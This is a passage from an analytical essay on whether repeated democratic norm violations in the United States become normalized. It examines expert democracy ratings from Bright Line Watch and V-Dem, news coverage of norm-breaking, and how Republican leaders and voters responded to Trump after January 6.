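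This is good evidence that experts have not come to approve of norm violations. It is less informative about the 0–100 ratings, since a person can still condemn a tactic while giving a country that uses it a more lenient overall score. Surveys also can't detect much change in how strongly people disapprove of something when nearly everyone already disapproves of it.

During the recovery from 53 to 60, experts' assessments improved significantly on only two of the 35 principles between September 2025 and the following February and March. The share who said the judiciary effectively limits the executive rose from 18 to 32 percent, and the share who said politicians do not use the military for political ends rose from 20 to 45 percent. The Supreme Court had just ruled against Trump's tariffs, and the administration had withdrawn the National Guard from several cities. The two improvements look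 more like responses to these events than habituation, since experts who were merely getting used to the situation would probably have become more positive about many principles at once. However, the overall rating rose only 3 points in that period and another 3 by July.

Experts also still reacted to bad news. During the winter survey, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, without congressional approval. Experts who answered before the raid rated US democracy 60 on average, and those who answered afterward rated it 56. The two groups were different people, so some of the difference may reflect who answered late rather than the raid itself.

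Experts have tended to be too pessimistic when they forecast specific events, such as an official defying a court. Bright Line Watch therefore adjusts their forecasts downward to match how often such events have happened. After the adjustment, the experts' forecast was a 14 percent chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. Human forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance at 17 percent.

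This pessimism makes complacency less likely, but it doesn't rule out normalization. Someone who has seen many violations may expect more of them because they now seem ordinary. In Bicchieri's terms, that person's empirical expectations have changed. The adjustment applies to predictions, so it can't be used to correct ratings of the present. Constant pessimism would lower the ratings of 2020 and 2026 equally, so it would affect the comparison only if experts became more or less pessimistic between those years.

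On the available evidence, experts have probably not loosened their principles, but it is unclear whether they still use the rating scale as they did in 2020. A rating of 60 in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that American democracy was in about the same condition as in 2020.

### V-Dem's downgrade of the United States

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg divides the task of rating democracies into hundreds of narrower questions, which over 4,200 scholars and other experts have helped to answer. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.79 in 2023. The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year, and V-Dem no longer classifies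 it as a liberal democracy.

The largest decline was in legislative constraints on the executive, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for executive oversight dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. At 1.4, experts considered Congress unlikely to question illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. V-Dem rescores the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 index still used the scores for the 2024 elections, which the report describes as free and fair.

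A White House spokeswoman told NPR (2026) that V-Dem was "blatantly biased". The Pew Research Center reports that Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit also lowered their scores for the United States in 2025. Their agreement makes an error specific to V-Dem less likely, although all three organizations rely partly on expert judgment and could share a bias.

V-Dem's scores suggest a larger difference between Trump's two terms than Bright Line Watch's do. V-Dem's score for the United States was 0.16 lower for 2025 than at the end of the first term, when it was 0.73. Bright Line Watch's experts gave an average rating of 54 in the three surveys between February and September 2025, 7 points lower than in October 2020. One possible reason is that Bright Line Watch asks for a single overall rating, which leaves more room for experts' standards to shift than V-Dem's questions about particular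 institutions do. But the two scales aren't interchangeable, and the difference may also depend on how much weight V-Dem's index gives to the institutions that changed most.

### How V-Dem corrects for strict and lenient experts

Experts who agree about the facts can still give different scores. If a country's legislative oversight is really 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, a lenient expert whose cutoff for a 3 is 2.5 would score it 3, while a strict one whose cutoff is 3.0 would score it 2. Averaging their scores would make the country's score depend on how many strict experts rated it.

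V-Dem partly addresses differences in experts' strictness with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that experts score on the same scale as real ones. If a strict expert also gives the imaginary countries lower scores than everyone else, the difference must lie in the expert, since everyone read the same descriptions. A statistical model uses these scores, along with those from experts who rate several real countries, to estimate each expert's cutoffs between points on the scale. It can then treat a strict expert's 2 and a lenient expert's 3 as the same judgment. The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic.

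The correction works for differences between experts, but Little and Meng point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the model assumes each expert's standards stay constant over time. If every expert became stricter between 2015 and 2025, the change would appear in the model's scores as a decline in democracy. V-Dem recalculates scores for all years whenever it adds data, but the recalculation relies on the same assumption. Detecting a change in standards would require experts to score the same vignettes again years later.

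Little and Meng express the problem with a model in which all experts share a bias that can change:

measured change = real change + change in shared bias.

If democracy declines by 10 points while experts become 4 points more lenient, their ratings will fall by only 6 points, and normalization will have hidden the rest. If democracy doesn't change but experts become 3 points stricter, their ratings will show a 3-point decline that never happened.

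### The argument that experts have become stricter

Little and Meng think something like the second case may have occurred worldwide. They compared expert ratings with indicators that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. If leaders were successfully undermining democracy in many countries, their parties should be winning more often and by larger margins. But ruling parties had lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Leaders were also not evading term limits more often. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number murdered had declined since about 2008.

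Expert ratings had meanwhile fallen modestly. Little and Meng's preferred explanation is that news organizations and scholars were paying far more attention to democratic backsliding, so experts heard about more violations and came to take the same behavior more seriously. They are less convinced that leaders had switched to subtler methods that vote counts don't reveal, because leaders who had become better at such methods should still be winning more elections, but they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

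If this criticism is right, experts now condemn what they used to overlook, which is the opposite of normalization. Levari and colleagues' main finding suggests another possible reason for such a shift. Military coups account for a much smaller share of democratic breakdowns than in the 1970s, and experts who see fewer coups might start counting lesser abuses as attacks on democracy. In the United States after 2025, where violations became more frequent, the same effect would tend to make experts more lenient.

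Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Election results are weak evidence of whether courts are independent or journalists are free to criticize the government, and modern leaders often do their damage in these areas. Knutsen and colleagues also objected to gaps in Little and Meng's data. To test for growing pessimism, they checked whether returning V-Dem experts had lowered their old scores for earlier years, and found no consistent tendency to do so. That counts against a general rise in pessimism among experts, but an expert could apply a stricter standard to recent years without revising old scores.

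Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, most of whom belong to Bright Line Watch, looked for signs of the bias among their own experts. If alarming news made people gloomier, heavy users of political social media should have rated democracy lower. In October 2022, experts who didn't use Twitter gave the United States 65, those who used it but didn't regularly tweet about democracy gave it 68, and those who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly gave it 66. In 2023, experts whom V-Dem had invited to contribute gave 12 of 13 countries higher average ratings than experts it had not invited. Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did.

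These comparisons make it unlikely that unusually pessimistic people dominate the ratings. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a change that affected all political scientists at once. Bright Line Watch also began its surveys only in 2017, after the period in which Little and Meng think the bias may have started.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses observable indicators to estimate the scores experts would give, and finds no change in the average level of democracy worldwide, or at most a modest decline. In V-Dem's 2026 report, the average country's score had fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak of 0.41, and the decline had been statistically significant since 2020. More years of data make chance a less likely explanation, but they can't settle the dispute about bias, because the margins of error also assume that experts' standards have stayed constant.

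The argument has since become partly philosophical. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three aspects of objectivity that participants in the dispute tend to conflate. For instance, an accurate count of ruling parties' election defeats can still be a poor measure of democracy if leaders are weakening the courts.

### What the dispute means for the American ratings

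Little and Meng's argument is about global averages and gives little reason to dismiss the American downgrade. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they agree with their critics that backsliding is occurring in at least some countries. The American decline was also much faster than the global one. Bright Line Watch's experts lowered their rating by 14 points in about five months, too quickly for a generational shift in their baseline to explain, though sudden alarm could have exaggerated the drop.

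The United States shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. The ruling party lost the presidency in 2020 and 2024, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress in 2026, so an index based on election results would show little decline. But V-Dem lowered the country's score, mainly because Congress had stopped checking the president.

After the midterms, political scientists told Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that democracy had come out ahead. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted a normal election in which most losers would concede. She told Sides (2026), in *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, that her optimism had been too cautious. Losing candidates had conceded so far, although some very close races were still undecided. Experts who expected much worse were too pessimistic about the election, but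 that does not make their ratings of Congress in 2025 wrong.

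## How news coverage treats repeated norm-breaking

Voters and political scientists learn about most norm violations from the news, so milder coverage could soften their judgments even if their standards stayed the same. Several newsroom routines could make coverage of a tenth violation shorter or more neutral than coverage of the first, but there is little direct evidence that this happens, and some evidence points the other way. American cable networks discussed Trump alongside authoritarianism more often in each campaign up to 2024, and Flemish newspapers kept portraying a radical-right party as an outsider for 17 years while it grew. There is clearer evidence from experiments that broadcasters can make extreme views seem more widely shared by airing them, even when the interviewer challenges those views.

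### Newsroom routines and the tenth refusal to concede

Suppose losing candidates for governor refuse to concede in ten elections in a row, despite having no evidence of fraud. The first refusal leads the news because nobody can remember anything like it. By the tenth, an editor looking for something new will probably give it a short item, even though ten refusals endanger elections more than one does. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* describes a similar pattern for school shootings, which news outlets seem to cover for less time as the novelty fades.

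Trump's defenders have made this complaint too. In September 2024, two months after a gunman tried to kill him, Trump was the target of a second assassination attempt. National Review's *The Media Response to the Trump Assassination Attempts Is Not Normal* (2024) argued that journalists reacted less seriously than one would have expected them to react to a single attempt ten years earlier.

Reporters also rely on officials to tell them what is in dispute. *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (Bennett, 1990) proposes that leading news organizations "index" the range of views in their coverage to the range that prominent officials express. Bennett tested this hypothesis on four years of New York Times coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He thinks reporters can reasonably favor officials most of the time, but not when official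 debate ignores a stable majority of the public or when officials' own conduct looks improper.

NBC covered human rights abuses in El Salvador while Congress was arguing about them, but nearly dropped the subject after Congress agreed to support a new civilian president there. When Bennett raised this problem with Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

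Coverage of the refusals to concede depends largely on how closely reporters follow officials. Suppose nine of ten prominent politicians condemn the first refusal, but only five condemn the tenth and the other five defend it. If news stories reproduce these proportions, critics' share of the quotations falls from 90 to 50 percent, whatever the public thinks. If officials only set the outer limits of the debate, one prominent defender may be enough for reporters to give both sides equal space from the start. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of news coverage during a crisis over Libya, points out that these interpretations predict very different coverage.

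Reporters do not always follow officials. In the Libya study, American journalists seemed to look abroad for critics of the dominant policy. Bennett expected indexing to apply less to elections, when reporters often introduce opinion polls themselves. *Unamerican Views* compares coverage of the September 11 attacks in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan, and argues that the indexing hypothesis does not hold outside the United States.

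Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on the Vietnam War offers another way to think about the tenth refusal. According to *The Uncensored War*, a Los Angeles Times review of the book, Hallin found that American journalists were remarkably docile, contrary to the legend that they undermined the war effort. He divided political discussion into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume everyone agrees and feel no need to be neutral. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they report both sides. In the sphere of deviance, they can ignore or dismiss a view.

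When a candidate first refuses to concede, there is still a consensus that losers must, so a reporter can state plainly that the candidate lost and is refusing to accept it. Once leaders of a major party defend such refusals, whether losers must concede enters the sphere of legitimate controversy. The reporter then quotes a defender and a critic, and may mention an old offense by the other party for balance. Hallin thought the boundaries between the spheres move with public opinion, so neutral coverage may be a result of normalization as well as a cause.

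Novelty and reliance on officials would therefore affect coverage differently. If every leading politician still condemned the tenth refusal, reporters who take their cues from officials would have no reason to soften their stories, but editors might still run fewer of them because refusals were no longer new. If half of those politicians had started to defend refusals, the stories might become longer and more neutral, because a dispute between the parties is newsworthy.

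### Interviews with extreme-right activists

*Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (Bolet and Foos, 2025) uses real interviews from 2018 to test what happens when a broadcaster gives an extremist airtime. On Sky News Australia, Blair Cottrell, the former leader of the United Patriots Front, said that Australia should not accept immigrants who were culturally too different, and the interviewer did not challenge him. The channel withdrew the interview within hours and later apologized. On Sky News UK, Tommy Robinson, a co-founder of the English Defence League, praised a halt to mosque building and linked refugees to terrorism and rape. His interviewer objected that stopping mosques violates religious freedom and asked for his sources.

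The experiments involved 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons, in samples designed to represent each country's adults. Participants were randomly assigned to hear either about two and a half minutes of the interview or a weather report. In Britain, some heard Robinson with the interviewer's challenges and others heard the same statements with the challenges edited out. All participants then said how much they agreed with the activist's statements and estimated what percentage of their compatriots agreed.

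The unchallenged interviews raised agreement by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.16 standard deviations in Australia and 0.18 in Britain. They also changed the perceived norm, raising Australians' estimates of how many others agreed by 2 to 3 percentage points and Britons' by 6. The table compares the two versions of the British interview with the weather report.

| Change compared with the weather report | Unchallenged interview | Challenged interview |
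|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Robinson's statements (0–100) | +4 | 0 |
| Estimated share of Britons who agree | +6 | +2 |
| Share who identified him as far right | +59 | +60 |

Critical questioning cancelled the effect on people's own views, but they still thought Robinson's opinions were slightly more common than they had before. The challenges did make him seem less respectable. About 37 percent of those who heard the weather report called him respectable, compared with 34 percent after the unchallenged interview and 27 percent after the challenged one. Cottrell did better because few Australians knew him. Without the interview, 87 percent had no opinion on whether he was respectable. After hearing it, about half said he was and about a third said he was not.

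Bolet and Foos had expected an interview on Sky News to have more influence than one on YouTube, because viewers trust Sky News more. They varied which outlet an announcer named, and it made no difference to agreement or perceived norms. The announcer named the outlet only briefly, at the start and end of the recording, so this was a weak test of whether a respected broadcaster lends legitimacy.

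Bolet and Foos estimate that the Cottrell interview may have moved some 2,000 of the channels' about 50,000 viewers to the right. Their estimate equates a 4-point rise in average agreement with 4 percent of viewers changing their minds, but the average would rise just as much if every viewer moved slightly. The estimate also depends on the effect outlasting the survey, which the researchers could not test because they corrected the activists' false claims immediately afterward.

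Each participant heard only one interview, so the experiments do not show what further interviews would add. The perceived norm moved more in Britain, where Robinson was well known, than in Australia, where Cottrell was not. This weakly suggests that an interview can still shift perceived norms when people already know the speaker's views, though the two countries and interviews differ in other ways. The statements were about immigration, Islam and crime, and perceived norms about elections may respond differently.

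### Whether coverage shrinks or softens

News outlets can publish fewer stories about a repeated violation even as a larger share of those stories criticize it. Suppose the first refusal to concede gets 100 stories, 60 of which call it a breach of democratic norms, while the tenth gets 20 stories, 15 of which do. The share of stories that identify the breach has risen from 60 to 75 percent, but the number of such stories has fallen from 60 to 15. Researchers therefore need to measure both the amount of coverage and its wording, since the amount alone would suggest that the press had lost interest and the wording alone would suggest that it had become more alarmed.

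For the Columbia Journalism Review's *The F-Word*, the data journalists Dhrumil Mehta and Aisvarya Chandrasekar searched the captions of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News from January 2015 to May 2024 for 15-second segments that contained "Trump" and a word associated with fascism, such as "authoritarian" or "dictatorial". These mentions more than doubled between the 2016 and 2020 election cycles and had more than tripled by the 2024 campaign. They peaked after particular remarks, such as Trump's statement that he would not abuse power as retribution "except for day one".

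This is evidence against the idea that cable news stopped noticing. But a segment could contain both words without criticizing Trump, and he was also giving the networks more to report. In *Donald Trump's words*, the political scientists Savin and Treisman found that words associated with violence nearly tripled as a share of his speeches, from almost 0.6 percent in 2016 to 1.6 percent in 2024. If coverage triples while the conduct becomes three times as extreme, journalists have not become more sensitive to it. Much of the increase in violent vocabulary came from talk of crime and war, so it is only a rough measure of norm-breaking, and these figures cannot show whether coverage kept pace.

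Coverage also varied widely by channel. Since 2022, MSNBC had linked Trump to these words 3,032 times, about 3.5 times as often as CNN and 4.5 times as often as Fox. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), which covers 2013 to 2025, found that MSNBC became markedly more liberal after 2016 while Fox grew steadily more conservative. Fox, which had made the link least often of the three, had the largest audience in March 2026, averaging roughly 1.9 million viewers a day, against 759,000 for MSNBC's successor, MS Now, and 641,000 for CNN, according to The Irish Times' *How Trump transformed America’s media order* (2026).

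The language of immigration reporting at four prominent American newspapers may have become less tolerant between 2014 and 2018, according to a study that Cepeda describes in *The ‘normalization of hate’ during the Trump era*. An immigrant-advocacy group paid for the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

Public awareness of the Trump administration's relationship with the news media appears to have declined in his second term. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, reports a Pew survey of 5,123 adults early that year in which 36 percent had heard a lot about that relationship, down from 72 percent in March 2017. General inattention probably doesn't explain the decline, because most people in the same survey were following news about the administration, as the title of Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Say They Are Tuned In to News* indicates. The conflict had not eased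 either. The Reuters Institute's *United States* describes how the White House shut the Associated Press out of many events, and Trump sued CBS for $20 billion and called for it to lose its license.

People may have heard less about norm violations because outlets reported less, because audiences skipped familiar stories, or because other news displaced the coverage. If outlets did report less, habituation is only one possible reason. An editor whose company faces a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation has a motive to be careful, even if violations are just as shocking to them as before.

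The best long-term evidence from Europe concerns Vlaams Blok, a Flemish radical-right party that grew without interruption from 1987 to 2004 and became the largest Flemish opposition party in Belgium's parliament. *The evolution of a media image* examines 2,356 articles from three newspapers over that period. Coverage became more nuanced, but even as the party gained votes and became familiar, the newspapers still presented it mainly as the controversial outsider that journalists had portrayed in the 1980s.

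Critics think the British press has been less steadfast. The Loop's *Why we need to halt ‘hard right’ in its tracks* objects to the growing tendency to call parties such as Reform UK "hard right" instead of "far right". Samaras (2026), in *Misuse, mislabelling, and the broken path of the ‘hard-right’*, studied 140 articles from seven outlets, including the BBC and Reuters, and argues that "hard right" is vaguer and can soften a party's image. He chose articles that prominently used the term and did not count how often journalists used the alternatives, so his study cannot show that "hard right" is replacing "far right". He also cites computational research that found a surge in the media's use of labels for right-wing extremism.

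Other European studies compare outlets or parties at a single point in time. *Cobertura mediática de VOX en los medios españoles* found that more right-wing Spanish outlets treated Vox more like a mainstream party. *Cross-national evidence of disproportionate media visibility for the Radical Right* examined about 21,500 online articles from five countries before the 2024 European elections. Radical-right parties appeared in headlines out of proportion to their share of the vote, especially in the last weeks of the campaign. This suggests that journalists had not lost interest in these parties, but frequent coverage can be friendly or hostile.

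None of these studies follows coverage of closely matched violations over time. A researcher could collect every refusal to concede a statewide race since 2016 and match the cases by office and margin of defeat. The researcher could then compare how many stories each refusal received and whether reporters themselves called the fraud claims false. Recording what party leaders said about each refusal would help separate indexing from fatigue.

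### The argument over sanewashing

In 2024 the writer Parker Molloy popularized the word "sanewashing" to criticize coverage of Trump. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the charge is that reporters quote the coherent-sounding lines of a rambling speech or post and leave out the rest, which misleads anyone who did not see the whole. One of her examples, according to ABC News' *Sanewashing?*, was a Trump post about the "radical left" and "fake news" that CNN reported simply as his agreeing to a debate.

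The critics' best argument is that readers can't correct for an omission they don't know about. Press Watch's *Normalizing Trump doesn’t just fail readers — it jeopardizes our future* cites a statement in which Trump called the military "the ultimate intervention" and said he would use it if he had to. Major outlets quoted his comments on the bond market from the same statement but ignored the remark about force. If newsrooms pass over such remarks because Trump often makes them, the public loses the chance to object. Dame Magazine's *Trump’s Extremism Isn’t a Footnote, It’s the Story* (2024) argues that newsrooms also make extreme statements seem mundane when they repeat his claims without checking them.

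Many journalists reply that choosing what to cover is their job. Gibbs (2024), in *How the Media Covers Trump Can Help It Earn Back Trust*, urged reporters to hold leaders to account for what they do and warned against spending energy on worst-case scenarios. If a newspaper treats every remark as an emergency and most come to nothing, readers may stop believing it even when a threat is real. Some journalists also doubt that they have the authority to declare an elected president abnormal. Media Matters' *How The Press Normalized President Trump* quotes the New York Times reporter Glenn Thrush, who wrote in 2017 that Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania had "normalized" Trump by voting for him. His reply illustrates Hallin's spheres, since winning an election moves a candidate into the sphere of legitimate controversy. But voters who choose a candidate do not necessarily approve of everything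 he does.

Outside the Beltway's *Sanewashing Trump Redux* adds that Trump's manner has been obvious to the public since before he won the 2016 nomination. This argument is persuasive about his way of speaking, which one more tidy summary is unlikely to hide, but less so about a new threat or policy, which people can learn about only if somebody reports it.

In *The media has made Donald Trump look more coherent than he is*, Harrington, Chorazy and Graham tested that claim with computational analyses of two of Trump's 2024 speeches and hundreds of articles that mentioned them. After the first speech, about the economy, Trump gave a confused 374-word answer to a question about the cost of childcare. Coverage focused on taxes and spending and largely overlooked the answer, which The New York Times mentioned only in the 24th paragraph of its article. After the second speech, at a rally in Pennsylvania,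 journalists were much more likely to report a crude remark about the golfer Arnold Palmer. Many articles also commented on Trump's incoherence, with traditional newspapers preferring words such as "meandering" and online outlets using "weird" and "bizarre".

Harrington and his colleagues picked speeches whose coverage had already drawn accusations of sanewashing, so even this mixed result may overstate how common the practice is. They also defend some of the news judgment. The New York Times had led with Trump's plan for a government efficiency commission, which later dismantled the US Agency for International Development and mattered far more than the childcare answer. Because the study covers only a few weeks of 2024, it cannot show whether journalists had become more forgiving since 2016.

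### Labels, challenges and trust

Bolet and Foos' results give some reason to doubt that calling violations undemocratic, as some critics want newspapers to do, would change readers' judgments. Most British listeners worked out from Robinson's words alone that he was far right, yet the unchallenged interview still moved people toward his views. The interviewer's objections barely changed how many listeners identified him as far right, but they made listeners less likely to think his statements were accurate. This suggests that showing a claim to be false has more effect than classifying the person who makes it. But the interviewer raised both moral and factual objections, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked.

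The study also cannot show whether criticism reduces an audience's trust in an outlet, because its main outcomes concerned the activist and his claims. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same report of a candidate's refusal to concede in three versions: one that is neutral, one that calls the refusal undemocratic, and one that explains why the fraud claims are false. They would then measure disapproval of the candidate and trust in the newspaper, separately for each party's supporters. If calling the refusal undemocratic lowered trust among the candidate's supporters without changing their view of him, the editors' worry would be justified.

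Criticism of a politician can also extend to supporters. *American Journalism and the Deviant Voter* found that news reports used different delegitimizing cues for Trump's voters than for Hillary Clinton's. Voters who feel insulted by a newspaper have a reason to distrust it regardless of how it describes violations.

Some experts now think the best approach is to let audiences hear more of Trump directly, according to ABC News. That would answer the complaint about selective quotation, but Bolet and Foos' findings suggest that people who hear false claims unchallenged tend to move toward believing them. Longer quotations with factual corrections would address both problems.

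Experiments on the moral repetition effect give some support to the argument that repetition dulls the audience's reaction, but the effect is small. Losing readers is probably a bigger problem for editors. Chugani notes in *From Trump bump to slump* that the surge of interest in news during Trump's first term had not returned 15 months into his second.

Journalists may also tire. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review (2025) recalled in mid-2025 that reporters had seemed more fatigued a year earlier than early in Trump's first term. That is one observer's impression, and tired reporters may still hold the same standards. Surveys could distinguish fatigue from lower standards by asking journalists every year how prominently they would cover the same hypothetical violations and what words they would use, much as Bright Line Watch asks experts to rate hypothetical countries.

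## Party leaders who move from condemning to accepting norm-breakers

Reporters who take their cues from officials will soften their coverage once leading politicians stop objecting to a violation. After January 6, 2021, several Republican leaders condemned Donald Trump and later supported him again. Their private remarks suggest that at least some had not changed their minds about him. Most Republicans in Congress who voted to impeach or convict Trump over the attack have since retired or lost a primary. But candidates who denied the 2020 result did slightly worse than other Republicans in statewide general elections, so a position that was safer for many of the party's members hurt the party as a whole.

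### Loyal, semi-loyal and disloyal politicians

In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), the political scientist Juan Linz distinguished three kinds of politician. Loyal politicians seek power only through elections and reject violence. Disloyal ones are willing to take or keep power by other means. Semi-loyal politicians mostly follow the rules themselves but excuse, tolerate or cooperate with people who break them.

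Levitsky and Ziblatt turned these categories into practical tests. *How Democracies Die* lists warning signs of a disloyal politician, such as rejecting election rules or tolerating violence. Their later book, *Tyranny of the Minority* (2023), focuses on semi-loyal politicians, because extremists seldom win power without mainstream allies. Levitsky and Ziblatt expect loyal party leaders to expel extremists, cut ties with undemocratic allies, condemn violence by their own side and, if necessary, work with rival parties to keep an extremist out of office.

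The last requirement is the hardest in a two-party system, where refusing to support a nominee helps the other party win. A leader might endorse a norm-breaker to get the judges or tax policies they want, much as voters do. Levitsky and Ziblatt would still call that leader semi-loyal because they judge leaders by their actions rather than their motives, so a leader can become semi-loyal without any change of belief.

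### Why leaders hesitate to condemn alone

Trump's second impeachment trial, in February 2021, shows why a leader's position depends on what colleagues do. Conviction required 67 votes, so at least 17 Republicans had to join the 50 members of the Democratic caucus. The Senate could then have barred Trump from future office by a simple majority.

A Republican senator might value Trump's conviction at 10 and gain 1 from voting with her conscience, but expect to lose 4 by angering primary voters. If *p* is the chance that her vote decides the trial, she votes to convict when 10*p* + 1 is greater than 4, or when *p* is above 0.3. If she expects only a few colleagues to join her, *p* is close to zero and she votes to acquit. Dozens of senators like her could therefore vote to acquit Trump even though they all want him convicted.

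A leader who condemns a violation early is partly counting on others to follow. If voters stay loyal to the norm-breaker and rivals within the party stay quiet, the leader faces the consequences alone and has a reason to back down. Each leader who backs down leaves the remaining critics more isolated. An endorsement also shows donors and future candidates that the party will tolerate the conduct, and Valentim and colleagues' German experiment suggests that voters notice such signals too.

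### Republican leaders after January 6

Hours after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, 139 House Republicans voted against certifying some of the election results. Four days later, Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, told colleagues on a recorded call that he would recommend that Trump resign. On January 13, the House impeached Trump for inciting the attack, with ten Republicans in favor. McCarthy said that Trump bore responsibility for the attack but voted against impeachment. In late January he visited Trump in Florida to discuss winning back the House.

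Seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump, making the total 57 to 43. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, voted to acquit, arguing that the Senate could not try a former president. In a speech right afterward, on February 13, 2021, he called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for provoking the attack and said the courts could still hold him accountable. McConnell endorsed Trump on March 6, 2024, the day Trump's last major rival for the nomination withdrew, and said Trump had earned the support of Republican voters.

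McConnell committed himself to supporting Trump long before he endorsed him. Twelve days after his February 2021 speech condemning Trump, he told Fox News that he would "absolutely" support him if the party nominated him again. By Levitsky and Ziblatt's test, McConnell was already semi-loyal that month. His endorsement three years later carried out that promise.

In early February 2021, House Republicans voted 145 to 61, by secret ballot, to keep Liz Cheney as their third-ranking leader after she had voted to impeach Trump. In May they removed her by voice vote. The secret ballot probably helped her in February, but it can't explain the whole reversal, because she kept criticizing Trump between the two votes and some colleagues wanted the argument to stop.

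### What happened to Trump's Republican opponents

Two of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump were still in office after the 2024 elections (NBC News, *Two Republicans who voted to impeach Trump after Jan. 6 return*). Dan Newhouse of Washington announced in December 2025 that he would not run again (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Impeacher Newhouse Won’t Seek Re-Election to House in 2026*, 2025). David Valadao of California lost in November 2026 (CBS News, *House Republican David Valadao, who voted for Trump's impeachment, loses reelection*, 2026). The table includes the seven senators who voted to convict.

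| Outcome | Voted to impeach (House) | Voted to convict (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Retired or resigned | Gonzalez, Katko, Kinzinger, Newhouse, Upton | Burr, Romney, Sasse, Toomey |
| Lost a primary | Cheney, Herrera Beutler, Meijer, Rice | Cassidy |
| Lost a general election | Valadao | Collins |
| Holds a seat in the next Congress | None | Murkowski |

Not every Republican who voted to impeach Trump left Congress as punishment for that vote. John Katko of New York denied that Trump's campaign against the impeachers had influenced his retirement and said he had a good path to victory, according to NewsNation's *Where are the 10 Republicans who voted to impeach?*. The primary defeats are stronger evidence of punishment. Tom Rice of South Carolina lost his primary by more than 25 points, Axios' *Impeachment Republicans dwindle* (2022) reports.

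Primary rules may have helped Newhouse, Valadao and Lisa Murkowski win re-election in 2022. All three ran in states where candidates of every party compete in a single primary, so they could advance without winning over most Republicans. But Jaime Herrera Beutler lost under the same rules as Newhouse, so the rules offered only limited protection.

Bill Cassidy of Louisiana had the support of the Senate's Republican leaders in 2026 (Touchberry 2026, *Trump-backed Letlow takes on Fleming in Louisiana Senate runoff*) and had spent a year trying to keep Trump from targeting him (Beaumont and Brook 2026, *US Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary*). He still finished third in the primary, with nearly 25 percent of the vote. American party leaders can endorse and fund a candidate, but they are weak gatekeepers because primary voters choose the nominee.

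Valadao and Susan Collins lost to Democrats, but neither defeat shows that voters objected to their votes against Trump. *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (Miller, 2026) attributes the defeat of five California Republicans to new district lines and a Democratic wave. Collins represented Maine, which Trump lost by about 7 points in 2024 (Stanton, 2026, *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*). Republicans who oppose Trump can survive more easily in Democratic-leaning seats, but their party also loses those seats first in a bad year.

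### Rewards in primaries and penalties in general elections

*House Republicans were rewarded for supporting Donald Trump's 'stop the steal' efforts* (Bartels and Carnes, 2023) tests whether voters punished House Republicans for siding with Trump. It measures support for him by members' votes on certifying the 2020 results in Arizona and Pennsylvania, on impeachment, and on a commission to investigate the January 6 attack. In contested general elections in 2022, members who sided with Trump did no better or worse than those who opposed him. They were less likely to lose a primary or retire, and more likely to run unopposed or seek higher office.

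Bartels and Carnes conclude that primary voters punished members of Congress who opposed Trump, as did the party establishment, including the donors and local officials who can encourage a challenger. In a broader comparison described by Good Authority, a political science website, members who voted against impeachment or the commission fared better than those who voted in favor. This suggests that the party rewarded loyalty to Trump after the attack, which is not quite the same as rewarding an attempt to overturn an election.

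*Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) covers candidates for governor, senator, secretary of state, attorney general and the House. It combines three lists of candidates who had denied the 2020 election result and compares them with other Republicans on the same state's ballot. In statewide races, deniers' vote share was about 3.2 percentage points lower, and the gap ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points in other versions of the analysis.

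A 3.2-point gap can decide an election. A Republican who would otherwise have won with 52 percent of the two-party vote would lose with 48.8, and the winner received less than 53 percent in 20 of the statewide races. But deniers may also have been less experienced or more extreme in other ways, so a candidate who dropped the claim might not have gained 3.2 points. The comparison also leaves out any votes that deniers and other Republicans alike lost because of the party's association with Trump's claims.

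Malzahn and Hall found no gap in House races, which agrees with Bartels and Carnes. One possible reason is that statewide officials help run elections, so voters have more reason to care whether those officials accept the results. Another is that many House districts lean so heavily toward one party that a candidate can deny the result without alienating many voters.

*Denying Democracy* (2023), a University of Pennsylvania paper on the House elections, complicates the second explanation. It reports a limited penalty for election denial, twice as large in districts that were either highly competitive or strongly pro-Trump. If that is right, voters in safe seats did penalize denial, but losing a few points didn't change who won.

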